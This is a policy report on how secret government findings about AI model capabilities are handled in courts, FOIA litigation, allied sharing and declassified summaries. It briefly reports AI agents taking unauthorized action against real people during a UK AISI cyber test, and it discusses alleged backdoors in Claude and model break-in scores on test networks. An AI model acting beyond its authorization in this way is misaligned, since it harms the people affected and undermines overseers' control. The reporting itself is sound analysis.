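| Private review | The judge | Nobody outside the government | Yes, in some cases |
| State secrets privilege | Officials, and sometimes the judge | The other side can dispute only the claim of secrecy | No |
| Classified Information Procedures Act | The judge, and usually cleared defense lawyers | The defense | Only what the jury also sees, sometimes as a summary |
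| Surveillance court | The judge and the appointed outsider | The outsider, who has no client | Yes |
| British closed hearing | The judge and the special advocate | The advocate, with little or no contact with the person represented | Yes |

Another British court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, sometimes rules on assumed facts without establishing the secret ones. In 2014 it considered whether mass interception of internet traffic would be lawful if the intelligence agencies were doing what Edward Snowden's documents suggested. It did not ask the agencies to confirm that they were. An American judge could similarly assume that M had passed the threshold and decide whether the government had the power to ban it. That would settle the legal question but not the dispute over the password.

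### TikTok v. Garland

In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. A House committee had heard classified testimony shortly before voting 50 to 0 for the bill. When TikTok challenged the law, the government filed classified evidence that the company and its lawyers could not see.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the law in December 2024 using only the public record. The Supreme Court also upheld it in January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, and said it had not considered the classified material. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed that choice. "Efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns," he wrote.

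Classified briefings may have persuaded legislators to pass the law, but the courts could uphold it without the secret evidence because the government's public case was strong enough. The Supreme Court relied mainly on the amount of data TikTok collected from about 170 million American users and on China's legal power to demand that data. It did not need specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, and the government admitted it had none.

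A ban on M would be harder to defend in this way if the best evidence for it were M's score on secret flaws, unless the government also ran an open test. *TikTok* does not prevent judges from using classified evidence in a later case, because the Court left that question undecided.

### The Anthropic designation cases

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal district court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

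The California case involved no secret technical finding. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. The rest of the record included emails, news articles and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. In the memorandum, Michael warned of "backdoors" and claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but nothing in the record explained how.

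Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access or change a model after delivering it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers argued instead that the company could build hidden behavior into a model before delivery. The department was well placed to check for this, since it and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for use. Yet nothing in the record described these tests or explained why they would fail to detect hidden behavior. If the department had a secret finding that Claude was unsafe, it did not use that finding to support its case.

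Some facts did stay secret. The memorandum included a complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. At a July 30 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin asked what the executive had asked, and the government's lawyer replied that the answer was not suitable for the public record (Parloff, 2026). The lawyer also objected to a question about whether agencies had expanded their use of Claude, saying that answering it would require confidential information. Anthropic's lawyer suggested discussing that question in camera.

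The gap in the evidence hurt the government's case. In the August 27 ruling, Judge Lin noted that the executive might have been asking whether Claude could do the job rather than whether it was right to use it. She acknowledged that judges owe the government deference on national security, but found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair procedure and broken the law on supply-chain risks. She also noted that the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The company might therefore have had people who could lawfully read classified evidence, if there had been any.

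On September 25, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding it by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law in that case lets the government show judges classified evidence that the company cannot see. But the reported argument was about a developer's control over its product, and no secret test of Claude appears to have decided the case. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

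The two courts applied different laws, so their rulings do not directly contradict each other. In California, the judge could assess the government's motives from its public statements about Anthropic, without technical knowledge. Her task would have been much harder if officials had said nothing publicly and filed a secret report claiming that Claude contained a backdoor.

### Protect Democracy's request

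People who are not involved in a court case can ask for government records under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 without giving a reason, and they can sue if an agency refuses. The agency must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest where it reasonably can.

On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the White House's unpublished AI framework. The agencies were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also sought the names of participating companies and the program's legal basis. It asked for similar records on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for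 software flaws that the June executive order created.

Protect Democracy requested only material it believed was unclassified. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group wanted to know the rules, the participants and the criteria for access, not the secret benchmarks or thresholds.

An agency normally has 20 working days to respond to a request. The National Cyber Director's office replied on August 17 that it would need longer because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests for the third quarter of the fiscal year, although it had received only 13 new ones that quarter. Delays are common across the government, which received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*.

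Protect Democracy sued on September 1. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and, by September 30, release the records or justify withholding them. It argued in part that speed mattered because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so a late disclosure would describe decisions officials had already made.

### Why there were 132 pages and then 60

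Marcus reported that the 132 blacked-out pages the government had released by September 15 revealed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein. The file's name identifies it as the first batch from the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the group narrowed its request that same day to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms that companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and records of the legal authority for both programs. On October 30, the National Cyber Director's office answered for all four agencies that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration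 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

The two page counts therefore seem to describe different sets of records. One office released 132 pages with nearly everything removed, and all four agencies then withheld 60 pages in full under the narrower request. Some documents could be in both sets, but not all, because the 60 pages include records dated as late as September 17, two days after Marcus wrote about the first batch.

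The government listed the withheld records in a Vaughn index, which describes each document and gives the reason for keeping it secret. The name comes from a 1973 case, *Vaughn v. Rosen*.

| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

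The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The 28 messages may contain part of a finding, since an email about access to a covered model could reveal the verdict on it if the email includes the model's name.

### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Claiming it for the framework seems inconsistent with an official's comment on August 3, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Obama's order on classification lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, but the head of the agency, the deputy or a designated senior official must direct the decision. The "grave damage to national security" predicted in the letter does not quite match the order's wording for either Secret or Top Secret. The mismatch may be careless drafting, but a judge could reasonably ask who classified the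 framework, when and at what level.

Exemption 3 covers records that another law requires the government to keep secret. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with officials about cyber threats and defenses. A company's report of a flaw in a router would plainly qualify, but government-written rules seem less likely to, except for any passages that repeat what companies had reported.

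Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. The government says it took the names of trusted partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. This is probably its best argument for withholding the names, because companies often keep their customers secret from competitors. The argument is weaker for any passage that explains how officials chose among those customers.

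Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government relies on it to protect communications with the president, discussions before a decision and legal advice. The exemption fits a draft executive order with lawyers' comments well, but it fits the finished framework much less well, because AI companies had reviewed a draft of it and officials later went through the document with them. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that documents exchanged with outsiders who had their own interests at stake did not count as internal.

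A district judge rejected a similar claim in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013). The government had withheld an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, arguing that it was a communication from the president. The judge ordered its release because officials had distributed it widely as settled policy. Protect Democracy could make the same argument about the framework, but to get it released, the group would also have to defeat the claim that the framework is classified.

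### How far judges defer

Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge reviews an agency's refusal afresh and the agency has to justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has explained. These rules favor the requester, but in practice judges give great weight to officials' predictions about national security.

In 1973, in *EPA v. Mink*, the Supreme Court refused to let judges inspect classified records about an underground nuclear test that members of Congress had requested. The next year, Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act, over President Ford's veto, so that judges could read such records in private and decide whether officials had classified them properly. Judges do not have to read them, however, and often rely on an official's written statement. They generally accept the statement if it is reasonably detailed and plausible, no other evidence in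 the case contradicts it, and there is no sign of bad faith.

Few requesters can overcome that standard. In 2012 a district judge ordered officials to release a classified document about their position in trade negotiations, finding that they had not justified their fear that releasing it would cause harm. The appeals court in Washington reversed the decision the following year, reasoning that the officials were better placed to predict how foreign governments would react. Protect Democracy's case is in the same circuit, so that precedent will count against it.

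Requesters do better when officials have already discussed the secret in public. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of a legal memorandum on killing an American citizen with a drone, partly because officials had repeatedly described its reasoning in speeches and testimony. Protect Democracy can cite the executive order, which classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The unnamed official's comment to Axios is weaker evidence because courts seldom treat anonymous remarks as official disclosures.

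Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the four exemptions as of November 6. The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage, so it could lose on three and still withhold the names of the trusted partners or the text of the framework. A judge could test the claims by spending an afternoon reading all 60 pages in private. Deciding whether the framework's rules would help an attacker should take much less technical knowledge than deciding whether M's break-ins were genuine.

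## Sharing findings with allied governments and their AI institutes

Close allies have their own cleared staff, secure buildings and laws against leaks, so they can receive findings that most American officials never see. But the US normally shares a secret with a specific foreign agency for a specific purpose, and that agency may have no role in testing AI models.

### How a secret crosses a border

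Under Obama's order on classification, an American agency can share another agency's secrets with a foreign government if a law, the president or the rules made under the order allow it, or if the agency that produced them consents. A policy dating from 1971 sets further conditions for military secrets. Sharing them must serve American foreign policy and military aims, and the ally must protect them about as well as the US does. The US must also gain at least as much as it gives away, and officials are supposed to share only what the purpose requires. Similar rules cover sharing intelligence.

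The US has also signed security agreements with allies, such as those with Britain in 1961 and Japan in 2007. These agreements match the two countries' classification levels and oblige each side to protect the other's secrets, but they do not entitle an ally to any particular secret.

Officials mark each document, and often each passage, with the countries that may see it. "NOFORN" means that no foreign government or citizen may see it without permission from the agency that produced it. "REL TO" comes before a list of countries that may see it. The list is often just "FVEY", for the Five Eyes: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That group grew out of a 1946 agreement between American and British codebreakers, so the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have long had a channel for sharing intelligence.

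How an analyst writes a report affects how much an ally can read. A sentence that contains M's score and the name of a router with an unrepaired flaw is likely to be NOFORN. If the analyst names the router in a separate sentence, the ally can read the score.

### The sender's control

A government that receives a secret cannot pass it to another country, or use it for a new purpose, without the sender's consent. Officials call this originator control.

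British courts tested the principle in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the US had imprisoned at Guantánamo Bay. A 2008 judgment included seven paragraphs summarizing what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment. The British government kept these paragraphs out of the published version, arguing that the US might share less if Britain released American secrets. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered their publication, largely because an American judge had already described the treatment in public. The 2013 act that created closed hearings then barred courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence material in cases of this kind.

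A British regulator that learned M's score from the NSA therefore could not quote it in a public decision without the NSA's consent. If GCHQ had added its own analysis, the regulator would need GCHQ's consent too.

### One finding and four possible readers

Suppose the NSA wants to warn allies about M. It marks the 40 flaws NOFORN because it still uses some of them for spying. It releases the score and method to the Five Eyes in an intelligence compartment. For Japan, it writes a Secret summary that gives the verdict and describes the threshold in words.

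| Possible reader | What it can read | Why it cannot read more |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ | The verdict, threshold, score and method | The flaws are NOFORN |
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | The same, but only staff with access to the compartment | A British clearance alone is not enough |
| Japan's defense ministry | The verdict and the description of the threshold | Japan is not on the list for the score |
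| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Nothing, unless the US agrees | The US sent the summary to the ministry for defense purposes |

GCHQ could not send Japan the score even if it thought Japan urgently needed it. The Japanese ministry also could not simply brief the country's own AI institute, which belongs to a civilian technology agency. The institute might test M on publicly known flaws, find nothing alarming and say so, while the ministry knew that M had passed the NSA's threshold.

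Governments can reduce this problem by how they set up their institutes. The French prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security helps run France's AI institute, so an American finding might reach the institute's testers more easily. Japan has also widened its clearance system with a law that took effect in May 2025, which lets the government clear people, including company employees, for secrets about economic security.

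### Nuclear findings

Restricted Data cannot travel under an ordinary security agreement. Section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the president authorize sharing it under a special one, with conditions that depend on the subject:

| Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Civilian reactors, production of nuclear material, health and safety | The exchange includes nothing about designing or making weapons |
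| Defense plans, training, enemies' nuclear capabilities, delivery systems | The ally contributes substantially to mutual defense |
| Weapon design | The ally also has made "substantial progress" on its own weapons and needs the data to improve them |

A 1964 agreement covers the second row for NATO members. The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 also lets the US and Britain exchange weapon designs. The two governments removed the 1958 agreement's remaining expiry date in 2024.

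Suppose the NNSA has a score sheet showing which of M's answers about bomb design were correct. The sheet would not obviously help Britain build better warheads, so it may not qualify as design data under the agreement. It fits better in the category of what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons, although that category was written in 1958, without terrorists using chatbots in mind. If lawyers accepted that reading, the likely recipients would be the Ministry of Defence and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads. The agreement lets each government specify who on the other side may see its information, so these recipients would need American consent to show the sheet to AISI.

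Japan has no nuclear weapons and cannot receive design data. The NNSA could still send Japan material that contains no Restricted Data, perhaps like the risk indicators it gave Anthropic.

### What the American and British institutes share

Much of the visible joint work by CAISI and AISI is unclassified testing, which most of these rules don't cover. According to AISI, the two agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. Later that year they published results from joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

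Their July 2026 report on the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows what they are willing to publish. Besides Kimi K3's own results, UK AISI and CAISI gave averages for the strongest American models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company network, 32 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, attacks that gave full control | 0 | 20 |

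They also reported that four closed models already on the market had broken into the whole network, with the best succeeding in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, compared with one for Kimi K3. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 percent. The browser test is stronger evidence that the Chinese model was behind.

The institutes published the report a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, and four days before the date Moonshot had set for letting anyone download the model. They could publish that quickly partly because the report had no classified passages to clear with each other's governments. They withheld some detail by describing the simulated network only in outline and grouping the American models together in the text. They also set no threshold for what would count as dangerous.

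Both institutes have contacts with agencies that hold classified information. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, the center is to lead "unclassified evaluations" and coordinate with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. It does this partly through the TRAINS Taskforce, which had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

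AISI's main public link with British intelligence is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. AISI lists joint work with the NCSC on how researchers should report weaknesses in AI safeguards and how defenders can use advanced AI. Both can publish this work, but more sensitive warnings appear to take other routes. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ have warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. The NCSC confirmed the cryptographic weaknesses AI had found in December 2026, after a US briefing.

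The NSA might therefore send GCHQ a secret finding about M while CAISI and AISI compared public scores for the same model. AISI's testers would see the finding only if someone at GCHQ thought to include them and they had the right access.

### The network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

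Only four of the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science belong to the Five Eyes, so the network is a poor place to share secrets. Members mostly exchange methods. In July 2025, AISI reported a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guide to good practice, explains how to choose a test, get a model's best performance and keep records that others can check. It is marked "OFFICIAL", the lowest of Britain's three classification levels.

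The guide covers tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need expert judges, and studies of how much a model helps people do a task. Those are the tests most likely to produce a secret finding. The network plans to cover agents next.

Canada's institute has written a paper for the network on what testers should share. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the paper favors openness about a test's purpose and method but recommends withholding details of jailbreaks and sensitive data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Members could then judge whether another member's test was sound, but they could not repeat it, as scientists usually do to check a surprising result.

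The members also have different interests. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network as well as for good measurement.

### Whether the US framework limits sharing

An ally with access to a model can test it and reach its own findings without receiving another country's secrets. In September 2026, however, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK's AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, which cites *Politico*. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model." Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, offering it only to American organizations.

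*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that no British law obliges companies to share their models, so AISI depends on their goodwill.

There is a reasonable case for a short delay. A model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems, and each additional tester with early access is another place someone could steal it from. AI agents had also taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine AISI cyber test, and on October 1 AISI described the security changes it had made. American officials did not publicly cite the incident as a reason for the request.

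The delay also hurts the US, since British testers may notice something the Americans missed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had similarly argued in July, after the June export-control directive, that keeping models from allies and their institutes weakens the evidence about what those models can do.

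On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer.

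After the reversal, it was still unclear what the unpublished framework allows. In August Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could be one of the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. Two days after the *Telegraph* story, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments among the open questions. The 28 messages about trusted partners that officials refused to give Protect Democracy might show whether officials were applying the framework in September or acting separately from it.

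Allies have responded by working more closely with one another. On October 13, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information about the risks and capabilities of advanced models and to explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). AISI had made agreements with Australia in May and Germany in June. These arrangements let allies share what they know, but most of the leading models are American. A tester who has promised a company confidentiality may also need that company's permission before sharing results with another government.

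Butcher reports that Britain also plans to seek common safety standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. For example, they suggest that it help set requirements for British firms that would test models used in critical infrastructure.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act of 2024 against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand their documents and test results. If those do not show whether a company has complied, or if the office is investigating a serious EU-wide risk, it can test the model itself and request access to it, including its source code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,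 whichever is higher.

Most of these powers apply only once a company puts a model on the European market, so the AI Office would have had little authority over Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only in the US.

Asking the developer would not get the AI Office a classified US finding either. The NSA may never have told the developer the score, and a developer that knew it would break US law by passing it on. The US government could send the finding directly. A 2007 agreement between the US and the EU covers classified information up to Top Secret and includes the Commission as a possible recipient. The AI Office would need cleared staff and a secure place to keep the document.

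No public record shows that the US has given the AI Office a classified finding about an AI model. American officials have a reason to hold back, because CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Office could use a finding to fine an American company, whereas AISI only tests and advises. An EU country's intelligence agency might receive such a finding, but it could not tell the AI Office without American consent.

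A secret finding would also be hard to use against a company that went to court. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled in favor of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism, because officials had produced no evidence for the allegations he disputed. The court accepted that officials could sometimes withhold evidence from the person concerned for security reasons, but judges would decide the case without any evidence that officials also withheld from them.

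The AI Office, like an American regulator, could treat the secret finding as a tip and run its own open test. It might need American permission even for that if the US had sent the finding for another purpose.

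## Declassified summaries

A declassified summary is a secret finding that officials have rewritten for release, leaving out the sensitive parts or describing them in general terms. Some legislators, lawyers and allied officials can see secret findings, but a summary can reach everyone, including voters. However, officials choose what to include, and readers cannot check the summary against the original.

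### How officials write a summary

A declassified summary is easier to write if the secret report's writers prepare for it. The drafter can start with the paragraphs they marked (U), for unclassified, though these may contain little more than background.

The authors can also write a less sensitive version of the findings below a "tear line". The name comes from paper reports, whose readers could tear off the bottom of the page and pass it to someone with a lower clearance. A 2012 directive from the Director of National Intelligence tells agencies to put the substance of a report below the line without identifying sensitive sources and methods. The text there can still be classified at a lower level, or it can be fit for the public. For the invented test of model M, it might look like this:

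| Original passage | Mark | Version below the tear line |
|---|---|---|
| M broke in through 26 of the 40 flaws listed in the appendix | Top Secret | M broke in through most of the flaws in the test |
| The threshold is 24 break-ins, so M is over it | Secret | M is over the agency's threshold |
| M had one day per flaw and no human help | Unclassified | The same sentence |

Every statement in the right-hand column is true, but readers cannot tell that M passed by only two break-ins.

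The draft then goes to every office that owns a secret in it. Suppose the report on M also cites an informant's account of how a foreign government plans to use such models. The NSA would review the passages about M's flaws, and the informant's agency would review the rest. Reviewers remove sources, such as the informant, and methods, such as the way the NSA finds flaws. They also check whether the remaining details would reveal a secret when combined with public information. A reviewer is likely to get more blame for a leak than for a vague sentence, so the text tends to become vaguer at each stage.

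The government must also decide whose name goes on the summary. A scientist who worked on the test it describes can answer questions about the method, while a cabinet secretary will get more attention but may have a policy to defend. The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002 in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, its senior panel of intelligence officials. An official review led by Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that the committee's name had led readers to put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.

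### Who can order release and how long it takes

Under Obama's order on classification, the official who classified the information can declassify it. So can that official's successor or supervisor, or someone to whom the agency has delegated the power. The Director of National Intelligence can declassify intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the agency concerned. The president can overrule all of them. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can order the release of information that an agency classified in violation of the order, though the agency can appeal to the president.

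The order also allows officials to release properly classified information if the public interest outweighs the expected damage. It describes such cases as exceptional and leaves the decision to the head of the agency or its senior official for classification. A regulator can request a summary of the test on M but cannot require the agency to release one.

Officials have no general deadline for writing a summary. If someone formally asks an agency to review a particular document for declassification, the agency normally has a year to answer under the regulations, plus 60 working days to decide an appeal.

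Agencies can work much faster when the president wants a result. In December 2016 President Obama ordered a review of Russian interference in that year's election, and the intelligence agencies published a declassified version on January 6, 2017. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted in April 2014 to release a summary of its report on the CIA's treatment of prisoners, but the summary didn't come out until December, after months of argument over what to black out.

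### A true summary that misleads

Suppose a government secretly studies whether a model helps people with one step in making a biological weapon. Twenty people try the task without the model and 4 succeed. Another 20 try it with the model and 9 succeed. Officials publish one sentence: "Success more than doubled when people used the model."

The sentence is true, since the success rate rose from 20 to 45 percent. But with such small groups, luck could explain much of the difference. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study, is:

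√(0.20 × 0.80 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.143, or 14.3 percentage points

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 28 points, on either side of the observed difference of 25 points, so it runs from about minus 3 to plus 53 points. The model might have helped a great deal or made no difference. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 12 to 38 points. That result would support the officials' sentence much better, but a reader of the summary can't tell which of the two studies took place.

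A few more facts would let a regulator judge the claim:

| Added fact | What the regulator could judge | What it reveals about the task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 succeeded without the model, 9 of 20 with it | How much of the difference could be luck | Roughly how hard it is |
| The organizers assigned people to the groups at random | Whether one group was more skilled from the start | Nothing |
| Participants had biology degrees but no laboratory experience | Whose abilities the result describes | A little about the skills involved |
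| Both groups had eight hours and an internet connection | Whether the model added anything to a web search | That someone can do it within a day |
| Graders did not know who had used the model | Whether the graders favored one group | Nothing |
| The testers had switched off the model's safeguards | Whether ordinary users would get the same help | Nothing |
| This was the only study of its kind | Whether officials chose the most alarming of several results | Nothing |

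None of these facts identifies the step or explains how to do it. Officials might still object to revealing that 4 of 20 people succeeded unaided, since that could encourage someone to try. They could instead publish only the group sizes, the difference and the interval. A careful reader who worked backward from those numbers would find two results that fit, either 4 and 9 successes or 11 and 16.

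The last row of the table matters because a study can make a useless model look helpful by chance. If a third of people can do a task with or without the model, a group of 20 using it will have at least five more successes than a group of 20 without it in about one in 15 studies. An agency that ran ten such studies would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one such result. If it published a summary of only that study, the public would conclude that a useless model was dangerous, even if every sentence in the summary were true.

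### The 2002 white paper on Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Days later, about a week before Congress voted to authorize war, they published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in a 2004 report and found that the public version expressed much more certainty.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
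|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tons, though the agencies had "little specific information" | Iraq probably had a few hundred tons, with no such caveat |
| Aluminum tubes Iraq tried to buy | Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed | "Most intelligence specialists" thought so, while "some" disagreed |
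| Small unmanned aircraft | Air Force intelligence doubted that their main purpose was to spread chemical or biological agents | No mention of the disagreement |
| Biological weapons | The main judgment did not mention attacks on US territory | Iraq could use them "potentially against the US Homeland" |

The authors also removed the phrase "we judge" from several sentences, so readers saw opinions presented as facts.

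The word "some" was particularly misleading because it hid which agencies had dissented. The Energy Department employed the government's leading experts on the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and the Air Force knew a good deal about unmanned aircraft. A reader who knew that these agencies had dissented might have given their doubts more weight than the majority's view.

Protecting sources cannot explain most of these changes. In July 2003, four months after the invasion, the White House released the estimate's main judgments, including the dissents and the admission about chemical weapons, so officials evidently decided that the public could see them.

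Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had read the secret estimate, got some corrections before the vote by pressing the CIA's director, George Tenet, to release more of it. On October 7 Tenet declassified several passages, including a judgment that Iraq seemed to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being. Few other senators had read the estimate, so few others could have known what to ask for.

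A faithful summary would still have misled people, because the secret estimate was itself wrong. Inspectors later found that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and the Senate committee concluded that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments. But a faithful summary would have shown how thin the evidence was and which experts disagreed, so the public and most members of Congress could have asked better questions.

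### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, mainly in Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health paid for both projects, and the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

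The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the mutations or the details of the methods, because it feared someone would copy the experiments. The journals were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

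Nobody could build such a channel in time, for several reasons:

- The research was unclassified. A 1985 presidential directive made classification the normal way to restrict federally funded basic research, and classifying the papers would have excluded most of the people who needed them.
- If the government kept the details in its own unclassified files, it might have had to release them to anyone who asked under the Freedom of Information Act.
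- Export-control laws generally exempt published research, but the exemption might not cover details sent privately to selected foreigners. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export license before he could submit his revised paper.
- Laboratories in many countries monitored bird flu and needed the list of mutations to recognize a dangerous strain. No organization had the authority to decide which of them qualified, and a secret shared with so many people would probably have leaked.

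The World Health Organization brought together flu experts, journal editors and others in February 2012. They agreed that setting up a restricted-access system quickly was not practical, and most preferred to publish the full papers after a delay.

The advisory board met again in late March to consider revised versions of the two papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Its members had received more information about the benefits and risks, and the government had just announced a new policy for overseeing such research. But Michael Osterholm, one of the six who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organizers had arranged the meeting to favor publication.

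The revised paper also corrected a misunderstanding. Fouchier had described his virus in alarming terms at a conference, and press reports suggested that it was both deadly and able to spread through the air. His team reported in the paper, which *Science* published in June 2012, that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died. The public could have learned this months earlier without seeing the list of mutations.

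Secret findings about AI may be easier for an agency to share when only a few people need to know. It can report a router flaw to the manufacturer, for example. But if a model finds a weakness in something that nearly everyone uses, the agency will face the same difficulty as the advisory board.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, using mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without the right key. As with a declassified summary, readers had to judge the claim without the evidence, and the companies had consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when". The statement was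 not strictly a declassified summary, because the companies had found the weaknesses in their own research.

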